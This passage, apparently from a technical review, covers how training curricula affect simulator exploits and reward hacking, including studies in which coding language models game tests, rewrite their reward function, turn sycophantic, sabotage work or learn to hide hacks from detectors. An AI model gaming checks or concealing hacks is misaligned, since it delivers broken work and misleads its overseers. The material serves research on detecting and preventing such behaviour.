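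A gate can also require the agent to pass tests of old skills before it advances. Gatmiry and colleagues retest every completed level and return to the easiest one the model fails. With a training method that saves memory but disturbs earlier learning, a curriculum that only moved forward ended at 51.0% accuracy, close to guessing, while one that could go back reached 97.4%. With ordinary training, both exceeded 99%, so going back matters only when the model forgets.

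*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to the physics of a simulated four-legged robot. Each phase widens the range of one kind of variation, such as motor strength or payload. To pass, the robot must stay up for 85% of the maximum episode length and follow its commands closely enough. It must also repeat the last conditions it passed, with tracking error at most 5% higher and reward at most 5% lower than before. If it passes, the program saves the policy, the optimiser and the curriculum state. If it fails, the program reloads the last saved version and tries a narrower range or a different kind of variation.

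The return test strongly affected the gate's decisions. The robot passed the length and tracking tests in 1,070 of 1,509 recorded phases, but in 414 of those 1,070 it had become worse under the earlier conditions. Episodes in these 414 phases were slightly longer on average than in the phases that passed every test, so episode length alone would have missed the problem. The curriculum made further progress soon after 86% of the phases that passed every test and 56% of those that failed the return test. This comparison is partly circular, because the same gate decides what counts as progress.

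### A fixed test suite

A designer can check for both forgetting and exploits by running the same set of tests after every stage. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a random seed that fixes everything unpredictable in the simulation. If the policy's own randomness is also switched off, any change in the result must come from a change in the policy. The method runs several trained policies on each candidate case and keeps cases that many policies fail but at least one passes, because a case that every policy fails can't show which policy is better. It also favours cases that produce different kinds of behaviour.

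Some policies used for this selection may pass by exploiting the simulator, so the pass condition has to exclude impossible physics. The suite below is an example for a robot hand that lifts a block. Nobody has tested these numbers.

| Test | Episodes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Each earlier task, under the final physics | 500 per task | Success at most 5 percentage points below its best so far |
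| The full task, with all exploit detectors on | 3,000 | No exploits |
| Starts close to a known exploit, such as a fingertip already pressed into the block | 200 | No more exploits than after the previous stage |
| A saved policy that uses the exploit | 100 | The detector flags nearly every episode |

All four tests should also log joint limits, motor forces and overlap depth. If the 3,000 episodes contain no exploit, the true exploit rate is probably below 0.1%. The tests include starts close to an exploit because a policy may seldom reach those states by itself, and a change in its behavior there can be an early sign of trouble. Running the saved policy checks whether the detector still works, since a change to the simulator might break it. The saved policy's return under the next stage's reward also shows whether the exploit still yields a higher return than the intended grasp.

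The designer should hold back some test cases from decisions about when to advance and which saved policy to use, because repeatedly choosing by the same tests favours policies that happen to pass them. The designer should also rerun retired tests occasionally. *ARISE* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, stops scoring a behaviour once the agent shows it reliably. In later checks on fixed tasks, pass rates for three such behaviours were still above 90%.

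Testing should continue after the last stage, because an exploit can become rarer at first and take over later, as in the earlier numerical example. No study has established how long this testing should last. A practical approach is to set aside the finished policy and train a copy under the final conditions for about as long as the whole curriculum took, running the suite at regular intervals. If the copy learns an exploit, the finished policy may still be usable as it is, but further training in that simulator could teach it the same exploit.

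## Letting an algorithm choose the training tasks

In most of the curricula described so far, a person designed the stages and a gate controlled when the agent moved between them. An automatic curriculum also leaves the choice of tasks to an algorithm. Agents can set each other's tasks by competing, or a separate program can pick the training environments where the agent can still improve most. Either way, the designer doesn't know in advance which tasks the agent will meet, so it is harder to check them for exploits.

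### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. After that, the hiders gain 1 point per step if all of them are hidden and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. Agents get no reward for using the objects.

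As one team improves, the other faces a harder task. Researchers call the resulting sequence of tasks an autocurriculum. In this game it produced six strategies.

| Total episodes | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
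| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, but the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" on it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent's movement command apply a force to its own body even when it is not touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. A person standing on a crate cannot move it by gripping it and trying to walk. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing but found it exciting.

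The hiders' success made the exploit more valuable to the seekers. A seeker team that is shut out for all 144 steps after the preparation period scores −144. If it surfs into the shelter halfway through and keeps a hider in view, it scores about 0. When the average return is close to −144, even clumsy surfing that works only occasionally has a large positive advantage when it works.

The exploit also appeared very late, about 270 million episodes after the last ordinary strategy. It would not have appeared in a smaller trial, since agents trained with a quarter of the standard batch size or less never learned to lock the ramps. The team tracked the strategies by logging how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Surfing showed up only as a slight rise in box movement, and the paper gives no count of how often seekers did it.

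### What the designers patched, and what came next

Agents found another exploit before box surfing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes an early version of the game in which the play area had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards for ever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The designers enclosed the area with walls and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, agents lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-metre square.

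After the patch, the agents developed the shelters and ramp strategies the designers had hoped for, then found new exploits. The seekers surfed, and the hiders used the enclosing walls, which had stopped an earlier exploit, to get rid of ramps. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, MuJoCo's contact model let it pass through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

A variant of the game shows how little a penalty may achieve. In it, seekers collected food and hiders tried to stop them. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but they used the preparation period to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in. This broke no physical law, although it defeated the purpose of the game. The designers tried three versions of a penalty for hiders who went near the outer wall:

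| Penalty for going near the wall | Training samples before hiders trapped the seekers |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| After the preparation period only | 70 billion |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion |

Under the strictest version, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away. Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, but none prevented the strategy.

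Competition can make an exploit less rewarding if the opponent has a countermeasure. When the hiders locked every box, surfing stopped working. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all, and the hiders' average reward continued to fall. The seekers had no countermeasure to hiders who ran away forever. A countermeasure can also be an exploit, as when hiders pushed ramps through the wall, because competition rewards agents for beating the opponent by any means the simulator allows.

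Randomising the environment even helped the agents reach the exploit. Baker and colleagues found that all six strategies emerged when they varied the walls, the starting positions and the number of boxes, but only two emerged with fixed starting positions and no walls.

*AutoDIME* (2022) combined the two kinds of automatic curriculum by adding a teacher algorithm that chose where the boxes and ramps started in a simpler hide-and-seek game. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisited hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI agent that receives only first-person images and carries skills from one round to the next. Such an agent starts with knowledge of objects and tools, so it might find both the useful strategies and the exploits with far less practice.

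### Choosing levels by regret

In unsupervised environment design, a program chooses the levels an agent trains on. A level is one setting of everything the designer left open, such as the layout of a maze or the friction of a floor. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the method as a game between a teacher, which picks levels that score highly on some measure, and a student, which learns to earn a high return on them. If the measure gives every level the same score, the teacher picks at random, which is domain randomisation.

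A common measure is regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level θ and the return of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a maze's exit, an impossible maze has a regret of 0 because no policy can do better than the agent. A maze the agent has mastered has a regret of 0 for the same reason. A solvable maze in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has a regret of 0.8. Choosing the levels with the highest regret therefore avoids wasting practice on impossible or mastered mazes, whereas choosing those with the lowest return would favour the impossible ones.

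The best achievable return is usually unknown, so programs estimate it. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes for regret. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the highest return the agent has earned on the level. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which an episode went better than the agent's own value network had predicted. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem worsens in larger environments. They propose a new estimate that did better in their tests.

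An early method, PAIRED, trained a second agent and treated a large gap between the two agents' returns as a sign that the first had something to learn. This measure could itself be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe trying PAIRED in a robotics simulation where the level-choosing program could change a joint's resistance during an episode. The program appeared to tell the agents apart. It applied stronger forces to the one meant to learn and made the task easier for the other, which widened the gap and raised its own reward. The researchers never fully established how it distinguished them. Training failed because a large gap no longer meant that the learning agent had something to learn.

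### Goal misgeneralisation

The best argument for regret as a safeguard comes from research on a related fault, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a stand-in goal that matched the intended one during training. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner, because that earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. If someone then moves the cheese, the mouse still runs skilfully to the corner. Unlike a simulator exploit, goal misgeneralisation doesn't require any error in the physics or the reward.

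Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare two training objectives. The *maximum expected value* objective seeks the policy with the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels Λ:

max over π of V(π; Λ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning and domain randomisation both aim at this. The *minimax expected regret* objective seeks the policy whose regret is smallest on the distribution that is worst for it:

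min over π, max over Λ, of G(π; Λ)

The paper calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal there. Let α be the share of such levels in training and β their share after deployment. On the other levels, any policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the theorems allow a shortfall of up to ε in whichever objective the training uses.

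With returns scaled from 0 to 1, training that maximizes expected value may accept a policy that pursues the stand-in goal perfectly and falls more than βC below the best return after deployment if α ≤ ε. Such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, within the tolerance ε. Under minimax expected regret, every policy that training may accept falls at most ε below the best return after deployment. This is because the level chooser could have selected the deployment levels, so regret on them cannot exceed the worst-case regret.

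For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum. After deployment, every level is distinguishing and C is 0.5. Maximum expected value then permits a policy that loses more than half of the possible return, while minimax expected regret permits a loss of at most 0.02. The theorem for maximum expected value shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

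The guarantee for minimax regret assumes that training can reach the distinguishing levels and that the level chooser finds the worst ones, although the bound weakens only gradually if the chooser finds levels that are nearly the worst. It also assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. Most importantly for simulator exploits, it assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong in such corner cases.

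### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three simple maze games. One was the game with cheese in the corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the stand-in goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake wasted time. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the trained policies on distinguishing levels.

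For domain randomisation to produce the intended behaviour, about 10% of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Below those shares, policies still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the stand-in goal on distinguishing ones, so a lack of skill did not cause the failures.

The team compared this with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) stores the highest-regret levels it has found and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also randomly edits stored levels to create similar ones. The team ran each method with two measures of regret. One was an estimate close to MaxMC, based on the highest return the agent had earned on the level. The other used the exact best return, which a graph algorithm computed for each maze.

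In the corner game, every regret-based version learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the exact best return learned the intended goal in all three games even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. In nearly every case, the level chooser selected distinguishing levels much more often than they appeared in the training distribution, as the theory predicts.

The other versions failed when distinguishing levels became too rare, because the methods must encounter such a level before they can store it. When training included none, even ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The edits in the main experiments could not do this.

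In the key game, ACCEL with the estimated return did worse than domain randomisation. The agent seldom gets a high return by chance on levels with only three chests, so the highest return recorded was far below the best possible and the estimated regret was too low. As a result, the level chooser neglected the levels that the agent most needed. Real robot tasks have no graph algorithm to compute the exact best return, so the same problem would arise there.

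### When an exploit counts as success

Regret is computed from the simulator's reward. If the simulator rewards an exploit, the best achievable return includes that reward, and an agent that uses the exploit has little or no regret. In hide-and-seek, a regret-based level chooser would have counted box surfing as good play. Such a chooser can steer an agent away from an exploit only if the exploit fails in some of the available levels.

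Suppose a gripper can lift a mug with a proper grasp or by wedging its fingers into a false collision surface. In level A, the exploit returns 1.0 and the grasp returns 0.8 because it sometimes slips. Level B uses a physics engine without the fault, so the exploit returns 0 and the grasp still returns 0.8. Level A makes up 95% of training.

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average return | Regret in A | Regret in B |
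|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always grasp | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exploit in A, grasp in B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy cannot tell the levels apart, maximising expected value leads to the exploit, which has an average return of 0.95, against 0.80 for the grasp. The largest regret is 0.8 for always exploiting and 0.2 for always grasping, so minimising the maximum regret leads to the grasp. If the policy exploited, a level chooser would keep selecting level B until the policy changed.

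Even then, minimax regret doesn't remove the exploit completely. A policy that exploits with probability q has a regret of 0.2(1 − q) in A and 0.8q in B. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.2. The ideal minimax policy therefore uses the exploit in a fifth of episodes, with a regret of 0.16 in both levels.

Like the earlier policy that had access to the friction, a policy that can recognise the level can use the exploit only where it works, and so have no regret in either level. The theorem's guarantee covers this policy because it earns the best possible simulated return in every level. On a real robot, the policy would work only if it treated the real world as level B. A designer should therefore avoid giving the policy inputs that reveal which engine or collision model is running.

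Without level B, the exploiting policy has zero regret, so regret doesn't lead the level chooser to discourage it. But if the exploit returned only 0.6 in level A, less than the grasp, always grasping would have zero regret in both levels, and a level chooser could help the agent stop using the exploit.

Estimated regret can even lead an agent to an exploit. Suppose the agent always grasps, and in one episode in level A its fingers accidentally catch on the false surface, earning a return of 1.0. If regret is estimated from the highest recorded return, the estimate is now 0.2 for A and zero for a level with no such accident. The level chooser therefore selects A more often, giving the agent more chances to repeat the accident and learn from it. No published experiment described here measures this effect, but it follows from how the estimate works. Designers can check for it by replaying the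 highest-return episode from each of the most frequently selected levels.

They can also exclude returns that relied on impossible physics, for example with an overlap limit like IndustReal's. If the exploit counts as 0 in level A, its regret there rises to 0.8 and the grasp has no regret in either level. But ordinary training on the corrected returns would also favour the grasp, so most of the benefit comes from correcting the reward.

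### When learning stagnates

Minimax regret can also stop an agent from learning things it could still learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze whose goal is hidden at the left or right end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing averages 0, while a policy given the goal's location would get 1, so the regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. Solving an ordinary maze in the same set gives a reward of 0.9, so the regret there is at most 0.9. A level chooser that always picks the highest regret eventually selects only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

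A training set designed against exploits could easily have this problem. In the mug example, minimax regret favours the grasp because the difference between levels A and B is hidden, but hiding it also leaves a regret of 0.16 that no training can remove. The level chooser would keep returning to those two levels and neglect any level with a smaller regret, even if the agent could still improve there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens in such cases. If the real world behaves like level B, the theorem allows the minimax policy to lose 0.16 in addition to ε, and that 0.16 matches the loss from using the exploit in a fifth of episodes.

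Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. Training first finds a minimax policy in the usual way. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels selected so far, and repeats the game over the remaining levels until none remain. The worst-case regret over all levels stays as low as before, and the worst-case regret over the remaining levels never rises.

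The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this by using several stores of levels in turn. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The reward was 1 or −1 when it could see which lever was correct, and 10 or −10 when it could not. Random guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, compared with at most 2 when it is visible. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. When the answer was visible, PLR still failed, while ReMiDi always chose correctly. In tests with four simulated walking robots, the agent could only guess the right action on some levels. ReMiDi's average returns on normal walking ranged from 193 to 344, and PLR's from −50 to 126.

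Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stagnation, and note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They also used exact regret, which is rarely available in real tasks. ReMiDi needs to know which sequences of observations are possible in each level, and this would be hard to determine for a robot with noisy sensors.

Another response is to replace regret with learnability, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* does. This measure favours levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. It might still favour the T-maze, which an agent solves half the time by guessing. It could also favour levels where an exploit works only occasionally, since the agent has not mastered those either.

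One risk of the refinement is that later rounds preserve the behaviour the policy has settled on for the first group of levels, including any exploit it learned there. In the mug example, they would preserve the exploit that appears in a fifth of episodes.

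## Ordering training problems for language models that write code

Most of the robot studies described so far measured task success and did not count exploits. Exploits are easier to count in language models that learn to write programs, because software can test and label millions of answers. Researchers have used these labels to measure when an exploit becomes dominant during training and whether the order of the problems makes a difference.

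### Why automatic tests resemble a simulator

A coding model reads a programming problem, writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes automatic tests. The designer wants working code, and the tests stand in for that aim much as a physics engine stands in for the real world. The tests cover only a limited number of inputs and may run alongside code that the model wrote, so a program can sometimes pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call such a program a hack. The flaw is in the reward rather than in simulated physics, but the earlier comparison of returns still applies.

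Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on two sets of problems with known loopholes. In one set, the model could influence the check that graded it. In the other, the check covered only the examples printed in the problem. The reward was

r = 0.5 C + 3 P

where C is 1 if the program compiles and P is 1 if it passes either the real tests or the weaker check. Both are otherwise 0. A hack that compiles therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution, and it earns more on average while the model is unreliable. A model that solves a hard problem one time in five, and whose failed programs all compile, averages only 1.1 by attempting a real solution.

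### Measuring exploit onset

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The runs covered 33 recipes, each combining a starting model, an ordered set of problems, and settings such as the learning rate. The runs produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips.

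A program labelled each answer "correct", "hack" or "other". In the first set, working code still counted as a hack if the model had weakened the check. In the second, an answer counted as a hack only if it passed all the printed examples but failed every other test. This strict rule avoids counting flawed but genuine attempts as hacks, but it misses a hack that happens to pass one of the other tests.

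If H_t is the share of answers at step t that are hacks, the onset is

t_50 = min { t : H_t ≥ 0.5 }

or the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. A run that never reaches this level counts as having its onset at the last step. The threshold is high, because a model that hacks in 40% of its answers is still before onset. A designer who wants an early warning should choose a lower one.

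A model's hack rate before training poorly predicted when it would reach the threshold. Models that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach it than models that rarely hacked. Even with the same starting model, the timing changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

Runs with more answers per problem could start hacking earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model having more chances to discover a rare hack. Measuring this in training steps exaggerates the effect, though, because a step with 64 answers per problem uses four times as many answers as a step with 16.

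Onset also varied widely between runs of the same recipe. The median onset of five runs differed from that of five other runs by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% when the most hackable problems came last. A comparison of two orderings with one run each is therefore weak evidence about which is safer.

### How SimHack imitates a training run

To avoid running every candidate recipe many times, Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a small program that simulates how a model's behaviour changes during training. It does not represent the model's weights. For each problem it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer, starting from rates measured before training. Each simulated update has three steps:

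1. SimHack takes the next problems in the chosen order and draws the outcome of each answer at random from the current probabilities.
2. It compares each answer's reward q with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for the same problem, which gives an advantage a = (q − μ)/σ. The real training algorithm, GRPO, uses nearly the same quantity.
3. It uses these advantages to shift the probabilities of correct answers and hacks on every problem, including problems that were not in the batch.

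The third step works on the logits behind these probabilities. If Δ_t is how far the logits have moved since training began, the update is, apart from some smoothing,

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η_t (A_t Δ_t + b_t)

where η_t is the learning rate. A_t strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b_t adds new ones. Both depend on which answers the batch rewarded.

Reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others, since the real model uses the same weights for all of them. The first set has 992 problems with two behaviours each, which makes almost four million possible influences, too many to estimate separately. SimHack instead learns two short lists of numbers for each behaviour on each problem, one for how strongly it affects other behaviours and one for how strongly it responds to them. Multiplying one behaviour's effect list by another's response list gives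 the influence of the first behaviour on the second.

In the main test, the team fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random ordering, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean that SimHack ranked all the recipes correctly. For one recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and their onsets were all recorded as the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs.

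The ten small runs took about 133 processor hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Measuring the starting probabilities took further computation, with 1,024 answers per problem, or about a million in total. The larger model would generate that many in roughly 20 average training runs, but the measurement needs no weight updates and can be reused for every recipe with the same starting model.

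SimHack has been tested only on recipes that use the same pool of problems as its reference runs. It also needs examples of the exploit, so if only the larger model could find a loophole, the smaller model's runs would not show how it spreads.

The fitted influences can also be used to find individual problems worth inspecting. In the second set, many of the answers that passed only the printed examples were wrong programs. Programs that stored the expected outputs were much rarer but came to dominate training. SimHack ranks problems by how much rewarding a hack on each one increases hacking on other problems, and the answers it shows for the top three are all shortcuts. However, the real training runs tested different orderings, not the effect of removing these problems.

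### What a better order achieved

Deng and colleagues used four common orderings as baselines: random, most hackable problems first, most hackable problems last, and easiest first. They measured difficulty and hackability from the model's answers to each problem before training. They also designed orderings by hand to delay hacking, ran these through SimHack, and trained real models on the four most promising.

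The median onset for those four orderings was on average 96.6% later than for the baselines, which would move an onset at step 100 to about step 197. The problems were the same throughout, so the delay came from their arrangement. Across all eight orderings, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

Models trained on the four selected orderings also gave 4.7% more correct answers before the onset of hacking, a relative gain that would raise a rate of 30% to 31.4%. The gain is small given that these models trained for almost twice as long before hacking took over.

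It is unclear how much SimHack contributed to the delay, because people designed all the candidate orderings to postpone hacking and the team did not train models on the ones that SimHack ranked lower. The paper gives exact rules for the baselines but not for the four selected orderings, which makes the result hard to reuse.

Delaying onset does not prevent hacking. The loophole earned full reward throughout, and by onset half of the answers were already hacks. To benefit from the delay, a designer has to stop training in time and go back to a model saved well before onset, which requires a working detector. Deng and colleagues' detector could use the real tests and, for the first loophole, a reference solution, but a designer who had these could usually repair the reward directly. If the model finds a hack that the detector misses, the measured rate may never reach the threshold, and training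 will continue.

With this approach, the detector doesn't have to affect the reward. When training penalises detected hacks, a model can learn to hide them. If the problems are ordered in advance, the model gets no reward for deceiving the detector.

Blocking the exploit is still better where possible. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters that trained on a series of generated curricula, each matched to its current ability. Its benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while confirmed attempts at hacking stayed at or below 3%. The environment blocked every attempt, so training never rewarded a successful hack. The result shows that an agent can improve over several stages without hacking becoming common, but not that the curricula reduced the attempts.

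### Easy problems first or throughout

Teaching easy problems first is common, but in the SimHack experiments hacking began earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that it leaves difficult problems until late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete only weakly with hacks the model has already discovered.

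The way GRPO calculates advantages makes it plausible. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a problem, exactly one is a hack, and every wrong program compiles. With the reward above, the advantages are:

| Correct answers among the other 15 | Advantage of the hack | Total advantage of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 7.06 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

When the model never solves a problem, training reinforces only the hack, and gives it a large advantage. When half of the answers are correct, the hack's advantage is less than a quarter as large, and the correct answers' combined advantage is eight times the hack's. When all the answers except the hack are correct, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the hack isn't reinforced either.

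In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three equally sized sets of coding problems. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They ran the training ten times on each set and counted a run as hacking when hacks outnumbered correct answers or when correct answers had almost disappeared.

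Without any other safeguard, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. To check whether easier problems only delayed it, Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in hacking. This is better evidence of lasting protection than the later start alone, but it comes from one model and one loophole, and longer runs could end differently.

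*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the text-game study described earlier, also found that the rate of hacking rose with task difficulty for most of the models and games. The models were not being trained at the time, so the advantages in the table cannot explain this result. A model may be more likely to try a loophole when it cannot find a real solution.

These findings are compatible with the early onset under easy-first ordering. Wong and colleagues changed which problems the model trained on but not their order, so the easy problems were available throughout. An easy-first curriculum uses up the easy problems early, then leaves the model with the hard ones. A reasonable schedule would therefore keep some solvable problems in every batch while raising the average difficulty, much as some robot curricula keep returning to earlier levels. Neither team tested that schedule. Wong and colleagues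 recommend curriculum learning against reward hacking, but their experiment supports only using easier problems.

### Staged training for models that reason about images

*Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (Deng, Du and colleagues, July 2026) seems at first to favour easy-first training. The team, which is not the one behind SimHack, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about pictures, charts and diagrams. They sorted the questions by how often a GPT model answered each one correctly in ten attempts and how many reasoning steps each question needed, then trained from easy to hard. Within each stage, they looked for the reasoning steps that most improved the chance of a correct answer and rewarded the model for getting those steps right.

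The team counted an answer as reward hacking if it was correct but its reasoning contained clear errors, contradictions or shortcuts. Ten human experts reviewed 500 answers from each of four benchmarks, and a strict majority had to agree. The reported hack rates were lower by 4.7% on MathVista, 3.3% on ChartQA, 2.5% on ScienceQA and 3.0% on MME.

These figures are averages over comparisons with two other published models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, which were trained differently, rather than with the same model trained without the curriculum. The paper gives no absolute hack rates and does not state whether the differences are percentage points or relative reductions. If the rates were near 10% and the differences are percentage points, random variation in independent samples of 500 could account for about three points. If they are relative reductions, the absolute differences are smaller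 still.

Other parts of the method could also have reduced hacking. The team turned multiple-choice questions into open ones to discourage hacking, and the reward for correct steps penalises some of the reasoning errors that the experts looked for. They report accuracy after each training stage but not hack rates, so the study cannot show whether going from easy to hard reduced hacking, had no effect or made it slightly worse.

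### Whether early gaming spreads to later tasks

The order of problems could also matter because a model that learns to game an easy task may then game others. Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024, in the experiment mentioned earlier where some language models came to rewrite their own reward function. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that success at the earlier, simpler forms of gaming made the later, more serious ones more likely. Like the further training described earlier, harmlessness training did not eliminate the rewriting, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. That review rates the overall evidence on reward hacking, from this study and one other, as a weak positive signal.

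The survey also describes later work in which models that learned from examples of low-stakes reward hacking went on to hack in new environments. In another experiment, which used a company's real training environments, models that learned to hack coding tasks later sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious goals.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports how exploitation spread between quite different tasks in a model deliberately trained to exploit rewards. Training on coding alone raised the model's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy alone raised its rate of gaming in code from 4.2% to 28.3%. A designer would expect less spread if each exploit were a separate trick, although a model trained specifically to exploit may generalise more readily than one that finds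 a loophole by accident.

The early stage of training can teach a model to game its checks even when nobody intends it. Coding models often learn from worked examples written by a stronger model before they start reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* collected about 16,000 such examples for a number puzzle and kept those that passed an automatic check. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks that got through because the stronger model occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution and the check was faulty.

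Without the examples, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After training on the examples, several of the other six began to hack within about 100 steps, and two reached rates of 80% to 90%. One model never learned to hack. The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests there, the share that a monitoring model judged to be hacks rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. These hacks took a different form from those in the puzzle, so the models had learned more than one specific hack.

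The same researchers then varied the share of hacks while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. Larger shares led to earlier hacking in all three models tested. In one model, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% whether hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples, so a smaller share only delayed hacking. In the other two, the 5% share also led to a lower final rate.

Removing every hack from the examples before training worked much better. In the most susceptible model, hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy tested. This filtering required an exact test of whether each solution was correct, but only once, before training began.

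That result fits Denison and colleagues' finding and the earlier experiment in which hacking returned soon after the faulty test did. Keeping gaming out of the first stage seems more reliable than removing it later, although no experiment compared the two on the same model and tasks.

Teaching good behaviour first does not give the same protection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a 20-billion-parameter language model in three stages to follow a set of rules or values, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. They measured hacking with new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by hacking or by treating particular inputs as special cases. The earlier training changed how the model behaved at the start but did not prevent the hacking, because the loopholes still earned reward.
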